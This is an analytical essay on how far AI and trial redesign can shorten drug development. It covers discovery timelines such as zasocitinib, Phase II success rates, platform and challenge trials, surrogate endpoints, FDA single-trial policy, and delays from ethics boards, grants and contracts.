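Nimbus was working on TYK2 by October 2017, when it signed a deal covering the programme with the drug company Celgene, and it identified zasocitinib in 2020. Phase II in psoriasis began in August 2021. Takeda then bought the drug for $4 billion up front, started Phase III in November 2023 and announced the first Phase III results in December 2025. If the FDA decides in March 2027, the process will have taken at least 113 months. If a conventional search would have taken five years, faster discovery saved at most about 27 months out of 140, or 19%, and less if Nimbus began well before the Celgene deal.

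Deucravacitinib, which Bristol Myers Squibb sells as Sotyktu, acts on the same protein as zasocitinib in the same disease, but chemists found it by more conventional methods. It took 70 months to go from the start of Phase II in November 2016 to FDA approval in September 2022, while zasocitinib will have taken 67 months.

Yet zasocitinib appears to be a considerably better drug than deucravacitinib, which it beat in a head-to-head trial reported in June (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib, according to *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (Stein Gold, 2026), an interview with the trial's principal investigator.

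In the two main placebo-controlled trials, about 70% of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin at week 16, against about 12% on placebo. A trial of some 30 people would usually detect a difference that large. Takeda enrolled well over a thousand, but it would have needed that many anyway to meet the safety guideline for drugs taken long term. A stronger drug saved three months in this case, though one pair of drugs can't settle the dispute between Amodei and Teslo.

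### Success rates by phase

Faster discovery could still help patients if AI also found drugs that fail less often. BCG's analysts reported that AI-discovered drugs had success rates of 80–90% in Phase I and about 40% in Phase II, though these rates are based on very few drugs.

| | Drugs that completed the phase | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval | Industry average, 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
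| Phase I | 24 | 21 | 88% | 68–97% | 52% |
| Phase II | 10 | 4 | 40% | 12–74% | 29% |

The Phase I result looks better than the industry average, but the comparison is weak. According to the FDA's guide for patients, about 70% of drugs pass Phase I, and chance alone could explain the gap between 70% and 21 out of 24. A small company whose value depends on one drug also has a strong reason to continue into Phase II when a larger company might stop. The Phase II sample of ten drugs is too small to tell whether AI has doubled or halved the success rate.

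No newer count of comparable quality confirms or overturns these figures. The analysis that found eight completed Phase II programmes can't be an update, since BCG had already counted ten by 2023. In its 2025 paper on rentosertib, which IntuitionLabs quotes, Insilico wrote that AI-discovered drugs had failed in Phase II about as often as others. Bilodeau likewise reports an advantage in Phase I that might not last. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of the commentary is based on the same ten drugs.

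AI may help more in Phase I than in Phase II. Pearlman (2026) argues in *The Power of the Gatekeeper* that success in Phase I depends mostly on chemistry that AI can learn to predict, whereas even a well-designed molecule will fail in Phase II if the theory of the disease is wrong.

### Where a 20% improvement saves most

Andreas Bender and colleagues, in a perspective in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* (2026), call the evidence of AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". They modelled what a 20% improvement in time, cost or failure rate would save at each stage of drug development. In Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026), co-author David Shaywitz writes that better clinical success, especially around Phase II, had the largest effect.

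A cost model published by Eli Lilly researchers in 2010 shows why. It gives typical costs, durations and success rates for each stage. In the model, 34% of drugs pass Phase II, so a company has to pay for 4.6 Phase II candidates for every drug it launches. The total out-of-pocket cost is $873 million per launch. The next table shows the effect of a 20% improvement to one stage at a time.

| Stage | Saved per launch if 20% cheaper | Saved per launch if 20% fewer candidates fail | Saved for a successful drug if 20% faster |
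|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, up to a candidate | $44 million | $13 million | 11 months |
| Phase I | $26 million | $60 million | 4 months |
| Phase II | $37 million | $166 million | 6 months |
| Phase III | $47 million | $65 million | 6 months |

Cutting Phase II failures by a fifth raises the pass rate from 34% to 47%. A company then needs only 3.3 candidates in Phase II per launch, and saves the cost of discovering and testing the candidates it no longer needs. The exact amounts are dated, and they leave out the cost of tying up money for years. Including that cost would make speed more valuable, but the ranking would not change much while the Phase II failure rate stays high.

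The last column favours discovery because it follows a single successful drug, which doesn't benefit when fewer others fail. But with the higher pass rate, an industry with capacity for 46 Phase II trials a year would launch almost 14 drugs a year instead of 10, if it could also run the extra Phase III trials.

Fewer failures can also bring forward the first treatment for a particular disease. Suppose a company tests candidates one after another, and each failure takes about six years across Phases I and II. With a 34% pass rate in Phase II, the company would have an average of 1.9 failures before its first success in that phase, compared with 1.1 at a 47% pass rate. The higher rate would shorten the average wait by nearly five years, even if each trial took just as long. That is more time than faster discovery saved rentosertib, even by the generous estimate. Companies that test several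 candidates at once would save less.

Much AI work nevertheless concentrates on finding molecules. Shaywitz compares this to searching for lost keys under a streetlight. Discovery has plentiful data and quick feedback, but researchers often don't know how a measurement in cells relates to what happens in a patient. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) quotes the investor Robert Nelsen, who wants more biological data and regulatory reform, and expects AI to disrupt the industry once both are in place.

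### More candidates for the same trials

Bruce Booth, a biotechnology investor who describes himself as a believer in AI, argued on his blog LifeSciVC in October 2026 that development could become slower if AI makes candidates easier to design without making them more likely to work. Pearlman summarises the argument in a reply. Small teams can now design molecules that once took a large company's research staff, but their models work best near targets and chemistry that scientists already understand, so many teams pursue the same targets. Booth counts more than 100 programmes worldwide for each of the eight most popular targets, and at least 30 targets with more than 30 programmes each.

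He expects these programmes to compete for toxicology laboratories, manufacturing capacity and trial patients, and he expects many of the resulting drugs to lose to existing treatments. He thinks this will lower the industry's productivity for three to five years before things improve. Because queues grow quickly near full capacity, a modest increase in drug candidates could make waits much longer. If 1,000 suitable patients a year are willing to join trials for a disease, one trial of 300 fills in under four months, but ten trials of that size take three years to fill.

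In a 2001 report that Booth cites as a precedent, Lehman Brothers and McKinsey warned that the human genome would flood companies with unproven targets and raise failure rates. The parallel is imperfect because companies that crowd around proven targets run less risk that the biology is wrong, but more risk of producing a drug nobody needs. Booth accepts that patients may benefit from the competition even if investors lose money. Zasocitinib, for example, was the second drug for a known target and seems to work better than the first.

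Pearlman agrees that a pile-up is coming but thinks spreading out to new targets wouldn't prevent it, because every candidate still has to pass through Phase II and more funding doesn't automatically bring more trial sites or patients. On this view, there was never a shortage of ideas. A commenter on an essay about "drug abundance" published by the venture capital firm a16z similarly objects that a preclinical candidate isn't yet a drug.

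The argument assumes that companies will take most of their extra candidates into trials. They could instead use AI to compare hundreds of molecules and test only the best one, which would add nothing to the queue for trials. This is the obvious choice for a single company, but when a hundred companies pursue the same target, each has its own best molecule, and none gains by leaving the trial to a competitor.

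## Can clinical trials be redesigned to finish sooner?

In the crowded disease described above, ten trials of 300 patients took three years to fill because only 1,000 suitable patients a year would join. Half the patients in each trial would normally get a placebo or standard care. If the ten trials shared one comparison group of 150, they would need 1,650 patients instead of 3,000 and would fill in 20 months, with the same drugs, hospitals and pool of patients.

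Researchers can also overlap trials, measure an earlier outcome, find patients faster or require less proof. These changes shorten different waits, and most of them reduce certainty or safety.

### Overlapping phases and early manufacture

The makers of the COVID-19 vaccines saved most of their time by starting each step before the previous one had finished. Moderna gave its first volunteer a dose on March 16, 2020, began Phase II at the end of May and began Phase III on July 27. It reached Phase III just over four months after the first human dose, whereas the average drug spends almost six years in Phases I and II. BioNTech and Pfizer wrote a single protocol covering all the phases, so they didn't have to set up a new trial for each one.

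Factories also made doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The US government agreed to buy 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion if the FDA authorised them, and it paid directly for much of Moderna's development and production. Americans outside the trials got their first injections three days after the first authorisation.

Companies can save time by starting later steps before a trial ends, but they lose the money spent on those steps if the drug fails. Suppose a company can save a year by spending $100 million on production before its Phase III results arrive. At the average Phase III success rate of 57.8%, it would lose $42 million on average. If AI raised the success rate to 90%, the average loss would fall to $10 million. Greater confidence in a drug therefore makes it cheaper to overlap the steps around its trial, even though, as Teslo says, it doesn't make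 the trial itself run faster.

In the Covid-19 vaccine trials, the interval between doses and the two-month safety follow-up took as long as they would have in any other trial. The companies also had to wait for participants to catch the disease. Pfizer's final analysis had 170 cases, which accumulated within months because the virus was spreading so widely. Researchers had also spent years before 2020 studying mRNA and the spike proteins of related coronaviruses, and the eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first American authorisation don't include that work.

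Heart inflammation, a rare side effect, was discovered only in 2021, after millions of people had had the vaccines. It affected roughly 1 in 10,000 male teenagers after the second dose, so a slower trial of the same size would probably have missed it too. The speed did prevent a long-term comparison with placebo, because the companies offered the vaccine to the placebo groups soon after authorisation.

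### Many drugs in one trial

The British trial RECOVERY tested treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19. Its organisers drafted a protocol by March 10, 2020 and enrolled the first patient nine days later. By early June about 175 hospitals had enrolled more than 11,500 people, roughly 140 a day. On June 16, 89 days after the first patient joined, the organisers announced that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths. By the end of June they had also found no benefit from hydroxychloroquine or a pair of HIV drugs.

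RECOVERY is a platform trial, which tests several drugs against a shared comparison group and can add or drop a drug without starting again. The organisers also kept doctors' workload low by using a short consent form and a brief online form for each patient, and by taking much of the later information from national health records.

A trial of a drug with a modest effect can still finish quickly if the outcome is common and comes soon. In RECOVERY, 22.9% of patients on dexamethasone died within 28 days, against 25.7% on usual care, a rate ratio of 0.83. Detecting an effect of that size takes about 1,200 deaths by the event formula, more than the 844 heart attacks that took over five years to collect in the earlier example. RECOVERY's comparison had nearly 1,600 deaths because about a quarter of the patients died within four weeks and hospitals enrolled patients quickly.

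To keep the trial simple, its designers let doctors and patients know who was getting which drug and collected little detail on side effects. Neither matters much when the outcome is death, but in a painkiller trial, patients' expectations could easily produce a false benefit. Sharing a comparison group is also risky, because an untypical group distorts the result for every drug. A prudent statistician would therefore use more than 150 patients in the ten-drug example and accept a somewhat longer trial.

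Platforms that run for years face another problem, because patients who joined the comparison group before a drug entered the trial may have received worse care than later patients. The brain-cancer platform GBM AGILE is designed to include data from these earlier patients and correct statistically for changes over time. In June 2026 the FDA revised its draft guidance on platform trials and on basket trials, which test one drug in several diseases. Platforms for most diseases will still not find 140 new patients a day.

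### Stopping before the planned end

A company that has planned its trial for a modest effect can still finish early if the drug is very effective. Many trials include interim analyses, in which an independent committee reviews the results partway through and can recommend stopping.

The committee can't apply the usual 5% threshold each time it looks at the data, because with five equally spaced looks, a useless drug would pass at least once about 14% of the time. A common solution is to require overwhelming results at the early looks and relax the threshold later.

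The heart-attack trial was planned for a hazard ratio of 0.8, with 844 events and five looks. If the drug actually halves the rate, the trial would take 68 months to reach all 844, ignoring recruitment. The committee has a little under an even chance of stopping it at the first look, after 14 months, and will almost certainly stop it by the second, after 27 months. Stopping early saves years, but a trial planned for the true effect would have taken only seven months.

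Trials that stop early tend to overestimate a drug's benefit, because a chance run of good results makes stopping more likely. Fewer patients also take the drug for a long time, which makes late side effects harder to find. In June 2025, the international body that writes shared standards for drug regulators published ICH E20, a draft guideline on adaptive designs, including those that allow early stopping. The guideline covers Europe and the United States.

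### Measuring an earlier outcome

A trial can finish sooner if it measures a surrogate endpoint instead of waiting for the outcome itself. This worked for imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts. Prasad and Makary (2026) point out in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that national death rates from the disease later fell sharply as doctors adopted the drug.

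Surrogates may also attract investment. In the 2015 cancer study that Teslo cites, about 92% of approvals for blood cancers relied on short-term surrogates, compared with about half for solid tumours. Blood cancers drew more than twice as much private research money as solid tumours.

In osteoporosis trials, bone density could stand in for fractures, because a scan can measure it long before enough patients break a bone. A 2020 pooled analysis of 23 placebo-controlled trials, with about 92,000 participants, found that drugs that raised hip density more over two years also prevented more fractures. A gain of 1.4 percentage points over placebo was enough to predict fewer spinal fractures with confidence, while predicting fewer hip fractures required a gain of 3.2 points. A trial could measure such gains in a few hundred people over two years, instead of following more than 10,000 people for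 three to five years.

The effort to qualify bone density as an endpoint took 12 years. Teslo blames trial data scattered among companies, a slow and opaque regulatory process, and weak incentives to pay for a marker that every competitor could then use. AI could help find markers and analyse the data, but it couldn't make companies share data from their old trials.

Regulators had reason to be careful. In a four-year trial that Riggs and colleagues published in 1990, fluoride raised spinal bone density by 35%, but the new bone was apparently brittle. Women who took fluoride had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 on placebo. In the 1980s, a large American trial tested two heart-rhythm drugs that suppressed the irregular beats doctors associated with sudden death. Of the 755 patients given one of the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

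The FDA can also grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate that is only reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and ask for confirmatory trials afterwards. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 cancer uses that received such approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of them (43%). The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, and companies had withdrawn ten. Some of the unconfirmed drugs may well help patients, since confirmatory trials often measured another surrogate, such as tumour growth. But the wait for survival results had moved to after approval, and in many cases the results still hadn't come.

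### Infecting volunteers on purpose

Researchers testing a vaccine usually wait for participants to catch the disease. In a challenge trial, they vaccinate some of the volunteers and then deliberately infect all of them. If half of the unvaccinated volunteers fall ill and the vaccine prevents 90% of illness, a trial with 30 people per group would produce about 15 cases in the unvaccinated group and one or two in the vaccinated group within weeks.

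The FDA approved the cholera vaccine Vaxchora in 2016 on evidence from a challenge trial, which avoided the wait for people to catch cholera naturally. In the trial of 197 volunteers, the vaccine prevented 90% of cases of moderate or severe diarrhoea when volunteers drank cholera bacteria ten days after vaccination, and 80% when they drank them after three months. Safety data were still needed, and more than 3,000 adults received the vaccine in other trials run mainly to collect them.

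Challenge studies also take time to prepare. In the first COVID-19 challenge study, British researchers put the virus into the noses of healthy people aged 18 to 29, and 18 of the 34 they analysed became infected. The first volunteer received the virus in March 2021, three months after Britain began vaccinating the public. The researchers had needed to manufacture a suitable strain and then find a dose that would infect people safely.

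Challenge trials, which deliberately expose volunteers to an infection, can give misleading results because the dose is artificial and healthy young volunteers may respond differently from the people who most need protection. A typhoid vaccine prevented about 55% of infections in an Oxford challenge trial but roughly 80% of cases among children in Nepal. Challenge trials don't work for cancer or dementia, and for infections they require either an effective treatment or volunteers at very low risk.

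### Finding patients with AI

AI matching aims to reduce the time staff spend reading medical records to find eligible patients. Unlu and colleagues tested it in a randomised comparison published in 2025, using 4,476 possible candidates for a heart-failure trial in Massachusetts. A language model screened half the records before staff checked them, and staff screened the rest by hand. The trial enrolled 35 patients from the AI group and 19 from the manually screened group.

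These are small numbers from a single health system. If enrolment did nearly double everywhere, recruitment in the heart-attack example would fall from 16 months to about eight. The trial of the stronger drug would reach its 88th event after 11 months instead of 15, and the trial of the weaker drug would take 60 months instead of 64. The saving of about four months is roughly a quarter of the shorter trial but only 6% of the longer one.

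Trial results are almost as certain when software matches patients to trials, as long as staff check the matches. But the software may overlook patients with sparse medical records, which would make a trial less representative. It would also save less time if every trial used the same software, because many trials would be competing for the same patients.

### Predictions that reduce the number of patients

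AI can also predict how each patient would fare without the new drug. Statisticians can use these predictions in trials where half the patients still get a placebo and researchers measure everyone's outcomes.

Patients differ for many reasons unrelated to the treatment, and this variation makes a drug's effect harder to see. Suppose the outcome is a memory score with variance σ², and the trial has n patients in each group. The difference between the group averages then has a variance of 2σ²/n. Before treatment starts, an AI model predicts each patient's score from age, scans, test results and so on. If the prediction has a correlation of r with the actual outcome, it accounts for a share r² of the variance. Adjusting for it leaves

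variance of the difference = 2σ²(1 − r²)/n

The trial needs only n(1 − r²) patients per group to get the same precision as before. That is 9% fewer patients at r = 0.3, 25% fewer at r = 0.5, and 49% fewer at r = 0.7. If a trial would otherwise recruit 1,000 patients at 40 a month, it would need only 750 at r = 0.5, so recruitment would take about 19 months instead of 25. Each patient's follow-up would last as long as before.

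These are upper limits, because most good trials already adjust for some baseline measure. If the memory score at the start of the trial correlates at 0.4 with the final score, adjusting for it saves 16% without any AI. An AI prediction with a correlation of 0.5 then saves only another 11%. The gain is also smaller for rare events such as heart attacks, because even a perfect estimate of a patient's risk does little to predict whether that patient will be among the 2% who have one this year.

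This method barely reduces the certainty of a trial's results. Patients are assigned to the drug at random, so bad predictions are about equally bad in both groups. They reduce the saving but don't make an ineffective drug look effective. In 2022, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted a version developed by the company Unlearn.AI for Phase II and III trials with outcomes measured on a continuous scale. The FDA has for years allowed trials to adjust for patients' initial characteristics.

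### Replacing patients

Trials could go further and drop the placebo group, comparing treated patients with simulated ones or with records of past patients. A trial of 1,000 people could then recruit 500 and finish recruiting in half the time. Such trials are also easier to fill because every volunteer gets the drug.

When simulated patients replace an untreated control group, an error in the prediction biases the trial's result. Suppose a model trained on old records predicts that 30% of untreated patients will get worse within a year, but better nursing has since lowered the true figure to 20%. A useless drug would then appear to reduce the number of patients who get worse by a third. Simulating a million patients instead of 500 would make the estimate look more precise without removing any of this error.

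*Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a revised draft guidance the FDA issued in June, warns that trials with external comparison groups often have a high potential for bias. The FDA will consider such trials when doctors know well how the disease progresses without treatment, the outside patients closely resemble those in the trial and had similar care, and the outcome is objective. The effect should also be so large that bias is unlikely to explain all of it. These conditions suit a drug that shrinks tumours that never shrink on their own, but they rule out most drugs for common chronic diseases.

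American law requires the evidence for a new drug to include clinical investigations, so simulations can't be the only evidence. Regulators accept simulations for narrower purposes. Another draft guidance that the FDA announced in June describes how companies can use computer models of the body to choose the first dose for human volunteers.

Between adjustment and replacement lies borrowing, which combines a trial's own data with earlier results. The usual tool is Bayesian statistics, in which researchers state what they believed before the trial and update it with the new data. In a simple version, an earlier trial counts as m patients and the new trial has n:

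combined estimate = (m × earlier result + n × new result) / (m + n)

If the earlier trial had 100 patients and the new one has 300, the earlier trial gets a quarter of the weight in the combined result. The company can enroll up to 100 fewer patients, but if the earlier result was a fluke, a quarter of its error carries over. Statisticians can reduce that error by giving the earlier data less weight, but the new trial then needs more patients.

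The FDA's January 2026 draft, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, gives the example of Rebyota, a treatment made from donated stool that prevents repeat infections with the gut bacterium *C. difficile*. The analysis of its Phase III trial incorporated data from a Phase II trial. The model estimated success rates of 70.6% on the treatment and 57.5% on placebo, with a 99.1% probability that the treatment was better. The FDA approved Rebyota in 2022. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026), the agency expects companies to justify their starting beliefs and success criteria and evaluate how the design would perform, all before the trial.

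### One confirmatory trial instead of two

The FDA traditionally expected two convincing trials, although Congress had allowed it since 1997 to accept one with confirmatory evidence. In February 2026 Prasad, then head of the agency's biologics centre, and Makary, then head of the agency, announced that one trial would be the default. The change is smaller than it sounds, because more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 had reached the market with a single such trial, according to BioPharma Dive.

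Under the June draft, a company could replace the second trial with trials of the same drug in a closely related disease, or with trials of similar drugs. If its single trial is highly persuasive, early-phase results may be enough. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that the burden may shift to the FDA to explain why it wants another trial. The agency also says it prefers clinical endpoints to surrogates, so the trials it still asks for will not necessarily be shorter.

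Prasad and Makary themselves report that a useless drug passes one trial 250 times in 10,000 but passes two only 6 times in 10,000. The effect on patients depends on how many of the tested drugs work. If 10% work and each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that does, 20% of the drugs that pass one trial are useless, compared with 0.7% of those that pass two. If half of the tested drugs work instead, only 2.7% of those that pass one trial are useless. Better prediction by AI would therefore make relying on a single trial safer if it raised the share of tested drugs that work.

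One argument is that modern biology supplies much of the assurance a second trial would give, since companies now know far more about how their drugs act. That is convincing for imatinib, but less so for diseases whose causes remain obscure, where the theory behind the drug may be wrong. The FDA's draft allows for a stricter statistical threshold in such cases. To match the false-positive rate and combined chance of success of two trials, a single trial would need about 1.6 times as many events as one ordinary trial, so the company would save about a fifth of the events needed for two trials rather than half.

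Prasad and Makary estimate that dropping a trial saves $30 million to $150 million. It may not save much time, because companies often run their two Phase III trials side by side. The asthma antibody GB-0895, for example, is in two trials of 786 people each. If the trials compete for the same patients, cancelling one could halve the recruitment time, but otherwise the remaining trial would take as long as before. A single trial of 786 people would also fall well short of the 1,500 expected under the safety guideline for a drug meant for long-term use. According to the June draft, a company may need a larger, longer or additional trial for safety alone.

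It is uncertain how long the policy will last. In BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, a critic finds it inconsistent with the agency's recent rejections of drugs for lack of evidence. Makary and Prasad have both left the agency. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*, reports that acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas said in July that two of their other articles were not statements of policy. The one-trial default has firmer support because the agency put it into a draft guidance and invited comments until September 22, but draft guidance is not binding. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reports that the FDA had another acting commissioner by December and that some analysts expect it to have no permanent one for the rest of President Trump's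 term.

For very rare genetic diseases, even one conventional trial may be impossible. In February, the FDA issued a draft for therapies tailored to a handful of patients, under which much of the case for a treatment rests on evidence that it corrects the known genetic fault. A broader plan for rare diseases followed in October. One analyst quoted in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) expects it to make approvals more predictable for investors.

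Europe had less need to change the number of trials it requires, because its guidance has allowed applications based on one pivotal study since 2001 if the results are exceptionally compelling. The EMA took a more novel step in March 2025, when it accepted an AI tool that helps pathologists read liver biopsies in trials for a type of fatty liver disease. The tool makes measurements of an existing endpoint more consistent, so a trial may need fewer patients, but it doesn't shorten the time the liver takes to heal.

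### Reviewing data as they arrive

The gaps between trials might shrink if regulators saw results sooner. In April 2026 the FDA announced two trials that report selected results to it in real time: an AstraZeneca Phase II trial in a form of lymphoma and an Amgen Phase Ib trial in lung cancer. The agency had already received and validated signals from the AstraZeneca trial. It hopes eventually to let a drug move from one phase to the next with almost no gap.

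Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's chief AI officer, told reporters that this could save "months, if not years" (Bloomberg Law, *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug Trials With Real-Time Data, AI*, 2026). No one has measured a saving yet. Rentosertib's long gap before Phase III shows how much time could be saved, but only part of such a gap depends on how soon the FDA sees the data.

With continuous access to trial data, early results could leak, and doctors may then stop enrolling patients or treat the groups differently. The FDA's June draft lists the confidentiality of interim results as a mark of a well-run trial. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development* explains that the agency will see only measures agreed in advance. Companies and academics have asked the FDA to set clear goals and metrics for a wider pilot, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify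 AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*.

### How short a trial could get

The heart-attack example shows roughly what several of these changes would do together. The trial of the stronger drug took 26 months: eight for start-up, 15 for recruitment and follow-up, and three for data cleaning. Suppose the drug joins a platform whose hospitals are ready within a month, AI matching halves recruitment time, and software cuts the last stage to one month. The 88th heart attack would then come after 11 months. But the trial would still take about 14 months, because the safety guideline requires 100 people to take the drug for a year, which is now the longest wait.

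If the company also moved from first volunteer to Phase III in four months, as Moderna did, human testing would take a year and a half, not counting regulatory review. That is close to Amodei's forecast, but it requires an exceptionally strong drug, a common disease, ready hospitals and no failed attempts. The same changes would shorten the weaker drug's Phase III trial only from 75 months to 62, unless regulators accepted a surrogate endpoint such as blood pressure.

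| Redesign | Main wait it shortens | Time or patients saved | What it gives up | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping phases, early manufacture | Gaps between steps | Moderna reached Phase III in 4 months | Money if the drug fails; early warning of harm | The longest trial |
| Platform trial | Start-up and recruitment | Ten drugs fill in 20 months, not 36 | Independent comparisons | Time to the outcome |
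| Interim analyses | Excess follow-up | A very strong drug stops at 14–27 months, not 68 | Precision, long-term safety data | Enough events to pass a strict threshold |
| Surrogate endpoint | Wait for the outcome | Bone density takes 2 years; fractures take 3–5 | Direct proof of benefit | Time for the marker to change |
| Deliberate infection | Wait for infections | Weeks of exposure instead of months or years | Relevance to frail patients; some volunteer safety | Preparing the strain, safety trials |
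| AI matching | Recruitment | About 4 months in the heart-attack example | Little, if staff check | Patients who exist and agree to join |
| Adjustment for AI predictions | Recruitment | Up to 25% fewer patients at r = 0.5 | Almost nothing | Full follow-up |
| External or simulated controls | Recruitment | Half the patients | Protection against bias | Full follow-up of treated patients |
| One confirmatory trial | Recruitment, if trials compete | Up to half of Phase III recruitment | Protection against false positives | Safety exposure |
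| Continuous review | Gaps between phases | Not yet measured | Some confidentiality | The company's own decisions |
| Platform, AI matching and faster analysis together | Start-up, recruitment and analysis | 14 months instead of 26 for the stronger heart drug | The costs above for each | One year of treatment, plus set-up and analysis |

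## How long do ethics boards, funders and regulators take, and can they be made faster?

The 14-month figure for the fastest version of the heart-attack trial assumes that hospitals are ready within a month and excludes the regulator's decision on the results. Real projects usually have to wait for both the hospitals and the regulator. A medical project may need a grant, an ethics approval, contracts between institutions, access to protected records, permission to give the first human dose, and approval of the finished application. Some of the people who grant these permissions keep a file for months but spend only about a day working on it.

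### Money, contracts and data

Grants are probably the slowest. One scientist, Blekhman, estimates that they take 12 to 18 months from submission to award, which is plausible where panels meet a few times a year and a second committee has to confirm their choices. Writing a proposal takes much less time. In a survey published in 2013, Herbert and colleagues found that Australian health researchers spent an average of 34 working days on each proposal to their main national funder. About one in five succeeded, so researchers spent about 165 working days writing for every grant awarded.

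Using AI to draft a proposal overnight would bring the award forward by a few weeks at most, and it could lengthen the queue. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has limited each lead researcher to six applications a year since September 2025, after one researcher submitted more than 40 in a single round. The NIH also bars reviewers from using generative AI on applications, because they would have to share confidential text with it.

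Funders can decide much faster if they ask for less. Fast Grants, a private fund for COVID-19 research, opened in April 2020 with a form that took under half an hour to fill in, and it promised decisions within 48 hours. In a later survey, 64% of the recipients who replied said their work wouldn't have happened without the money. Recipients have reason to praise a grant, though, and the survey can't show whether a slower panel would have chosen better projects.

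Contracts can take most of a year. *The Early and Intensive Motor Training for Spinal Cord Injury Trial* describes an international trial that needed close to 12 months for ethics approval, hospital governance and contracts together. At the four American children's hospitals mentioned earlier, contracts alone took 41 weeks. Lawyers negotiate who pays if a patient is injured, who owns the data and who may publish the results. These terms are mostly the same from trial to trial, so institutions can agree on the wording in advance. Hundreds of universities have signed a master agreement for sharing biological samples, under which two scientists need only a short letter. Standard contracts save time only if lawyers on both sides accept the agreed wording.

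Blekhman says that access to protected genomic data also takes many months, but again gives no measurement. Researchers can avoid part of this wait by analysing the data without receiving it. In OpenSAFELY, a British system built in 2020, they write their analysis using dummy records, the software runs it where the real records are stored, and staff check the tables it produces before releasing them. The team analysed the records of 17 million adults within weeks. This speed was only partly due to the design, because an emergency legal notice had removed the need for some of the usual permissions.

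### The origin of "50 to 138 days"

In *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*, Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues (2020) followed a single study of brain injuries through the ethics boards of 66 hospitals in 18 countries. Hospitals that needed only a local board's approval waited a median of 50 days, while those in countries where a central board reviewed the study first waited a median of 138. Hebenstreit and colleagues use these two medians as the ends of a range when they write that ethics approval takes an average of between 50 and 138 days, which misreads them.

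The overall median was 114 days, and individual hospitals waited from 1 to 535 days. No board rejected the study. The median of 50 days is fragile because it covers only ten hospitals, two of which got approval in a day. Without those two, it would be 61 days.

Other studies report mostly shorter times. *Operational Research to Support Rapid Evidence-Based Responses to Outbreaks* gives a median of 50 days for 16 COVID-19 studies (range 14 to 128). *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval*, which covers hospitals in poorer countries, gives a median of 35 days. Approval for an emergency study of mpox in several African countries took 3 to 11 weeks, according to *Ethical approval processes for research during public health emergencies in Africa*. These samples differ too much to show whether boards are getting faster.

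The hands-on work takes far less time. *Time and costs of the ethics approval process for retrospective studies* (Linderkamp, Papazacharias and colleagues, 2026) estimates 4 to 10 hours for the applicant and 4.5 to 8.5 hours for the committee in Hanover. These estimates came from ChatGPT and Gemini, and studies of old records are simpler than drug trials, so the numbers are rough at best. Even 20 hours of committee work would be only about 7% of the working hours in 50 days.

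| Permission | Elapsed time | Hands-on time | Main reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | 12–18 months (Blekhman's estimate) | 34 working days to write | Panel dates, second committee |
| Ethics approval | Medians of 35 to 114 days | Roughly 4–10 hours to apply, 4.5–8.5 to review | Meeting dates, questions, repeated reviews |
| Contracts | 41 weeks at four hospitals | Unknown | Negotiation between lawyers |
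| Protected data | "Many months" (Blekhman) | Unknown | Privacy committees, legal agreements |
| First human trial in the United States | 30 days | Unknown | Minimum set by rule |
| FDA decision on a finished drug | 10–12 months, or about 6–8 with priority | Unknown, but large | Reviewers' own work |

FDA reviewers check a company's raw data and repeat many of its analyses, so hands-on work fills much more of the time than it does in the other decisions. AI could therefore speed up an FDA review more than a decision by an ethics board that discusses a protocol for half an hour at a monthly meeting.

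Ethics approval is a small part of many projects. The eight researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed rated it among their least time-consuming tasks, at roughly two months of a 72-month project. It matters more when a trial needs the same approval at dozens of hospitals.

### Meetings and unanswered questions

At more than half of the hospitals in poorer countries, the ethics board met only once every one to two months. Suppose a board meets every T days and discusses an application n times before approving it. The application arrives, on average, halfway between two meetings, and every further round adds at least one full interval:

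average wait ≥ T/2 + (n − 1) × T

With monthly meetings, an application that passes at once waits 15 days, and one that needs three rounds waits at least 75. With weekly meetings, three rounds take about 18 days. The formula doesn't include the hours that members spend reading. In practice, a chair can often approve small corrections between meetings, which shortens the wait.

Writing an application that raises no questions therefore saves more time than writing one quickly. Timmers and colleagues found that boards mostly wanted researchers to explain their plans further. *EthicAlly* (2025) describes a prototype AI tool for the social sciences that points out problems a committee would probably raise, so that researchers can fix them before submitting. If the tool removed one round of questions at a board that meets monthly, it would save a month.

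Researchers cause some of the delay. In Norway and Denmark, they accounted for about two thirds of the time up to the first approval because they were slow to answer questions, but in France the board accounted for 95%. In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013) followed a study at 14 American sites, where researchers took 45 days on average to submit their application and boards took 14 days to approve it.

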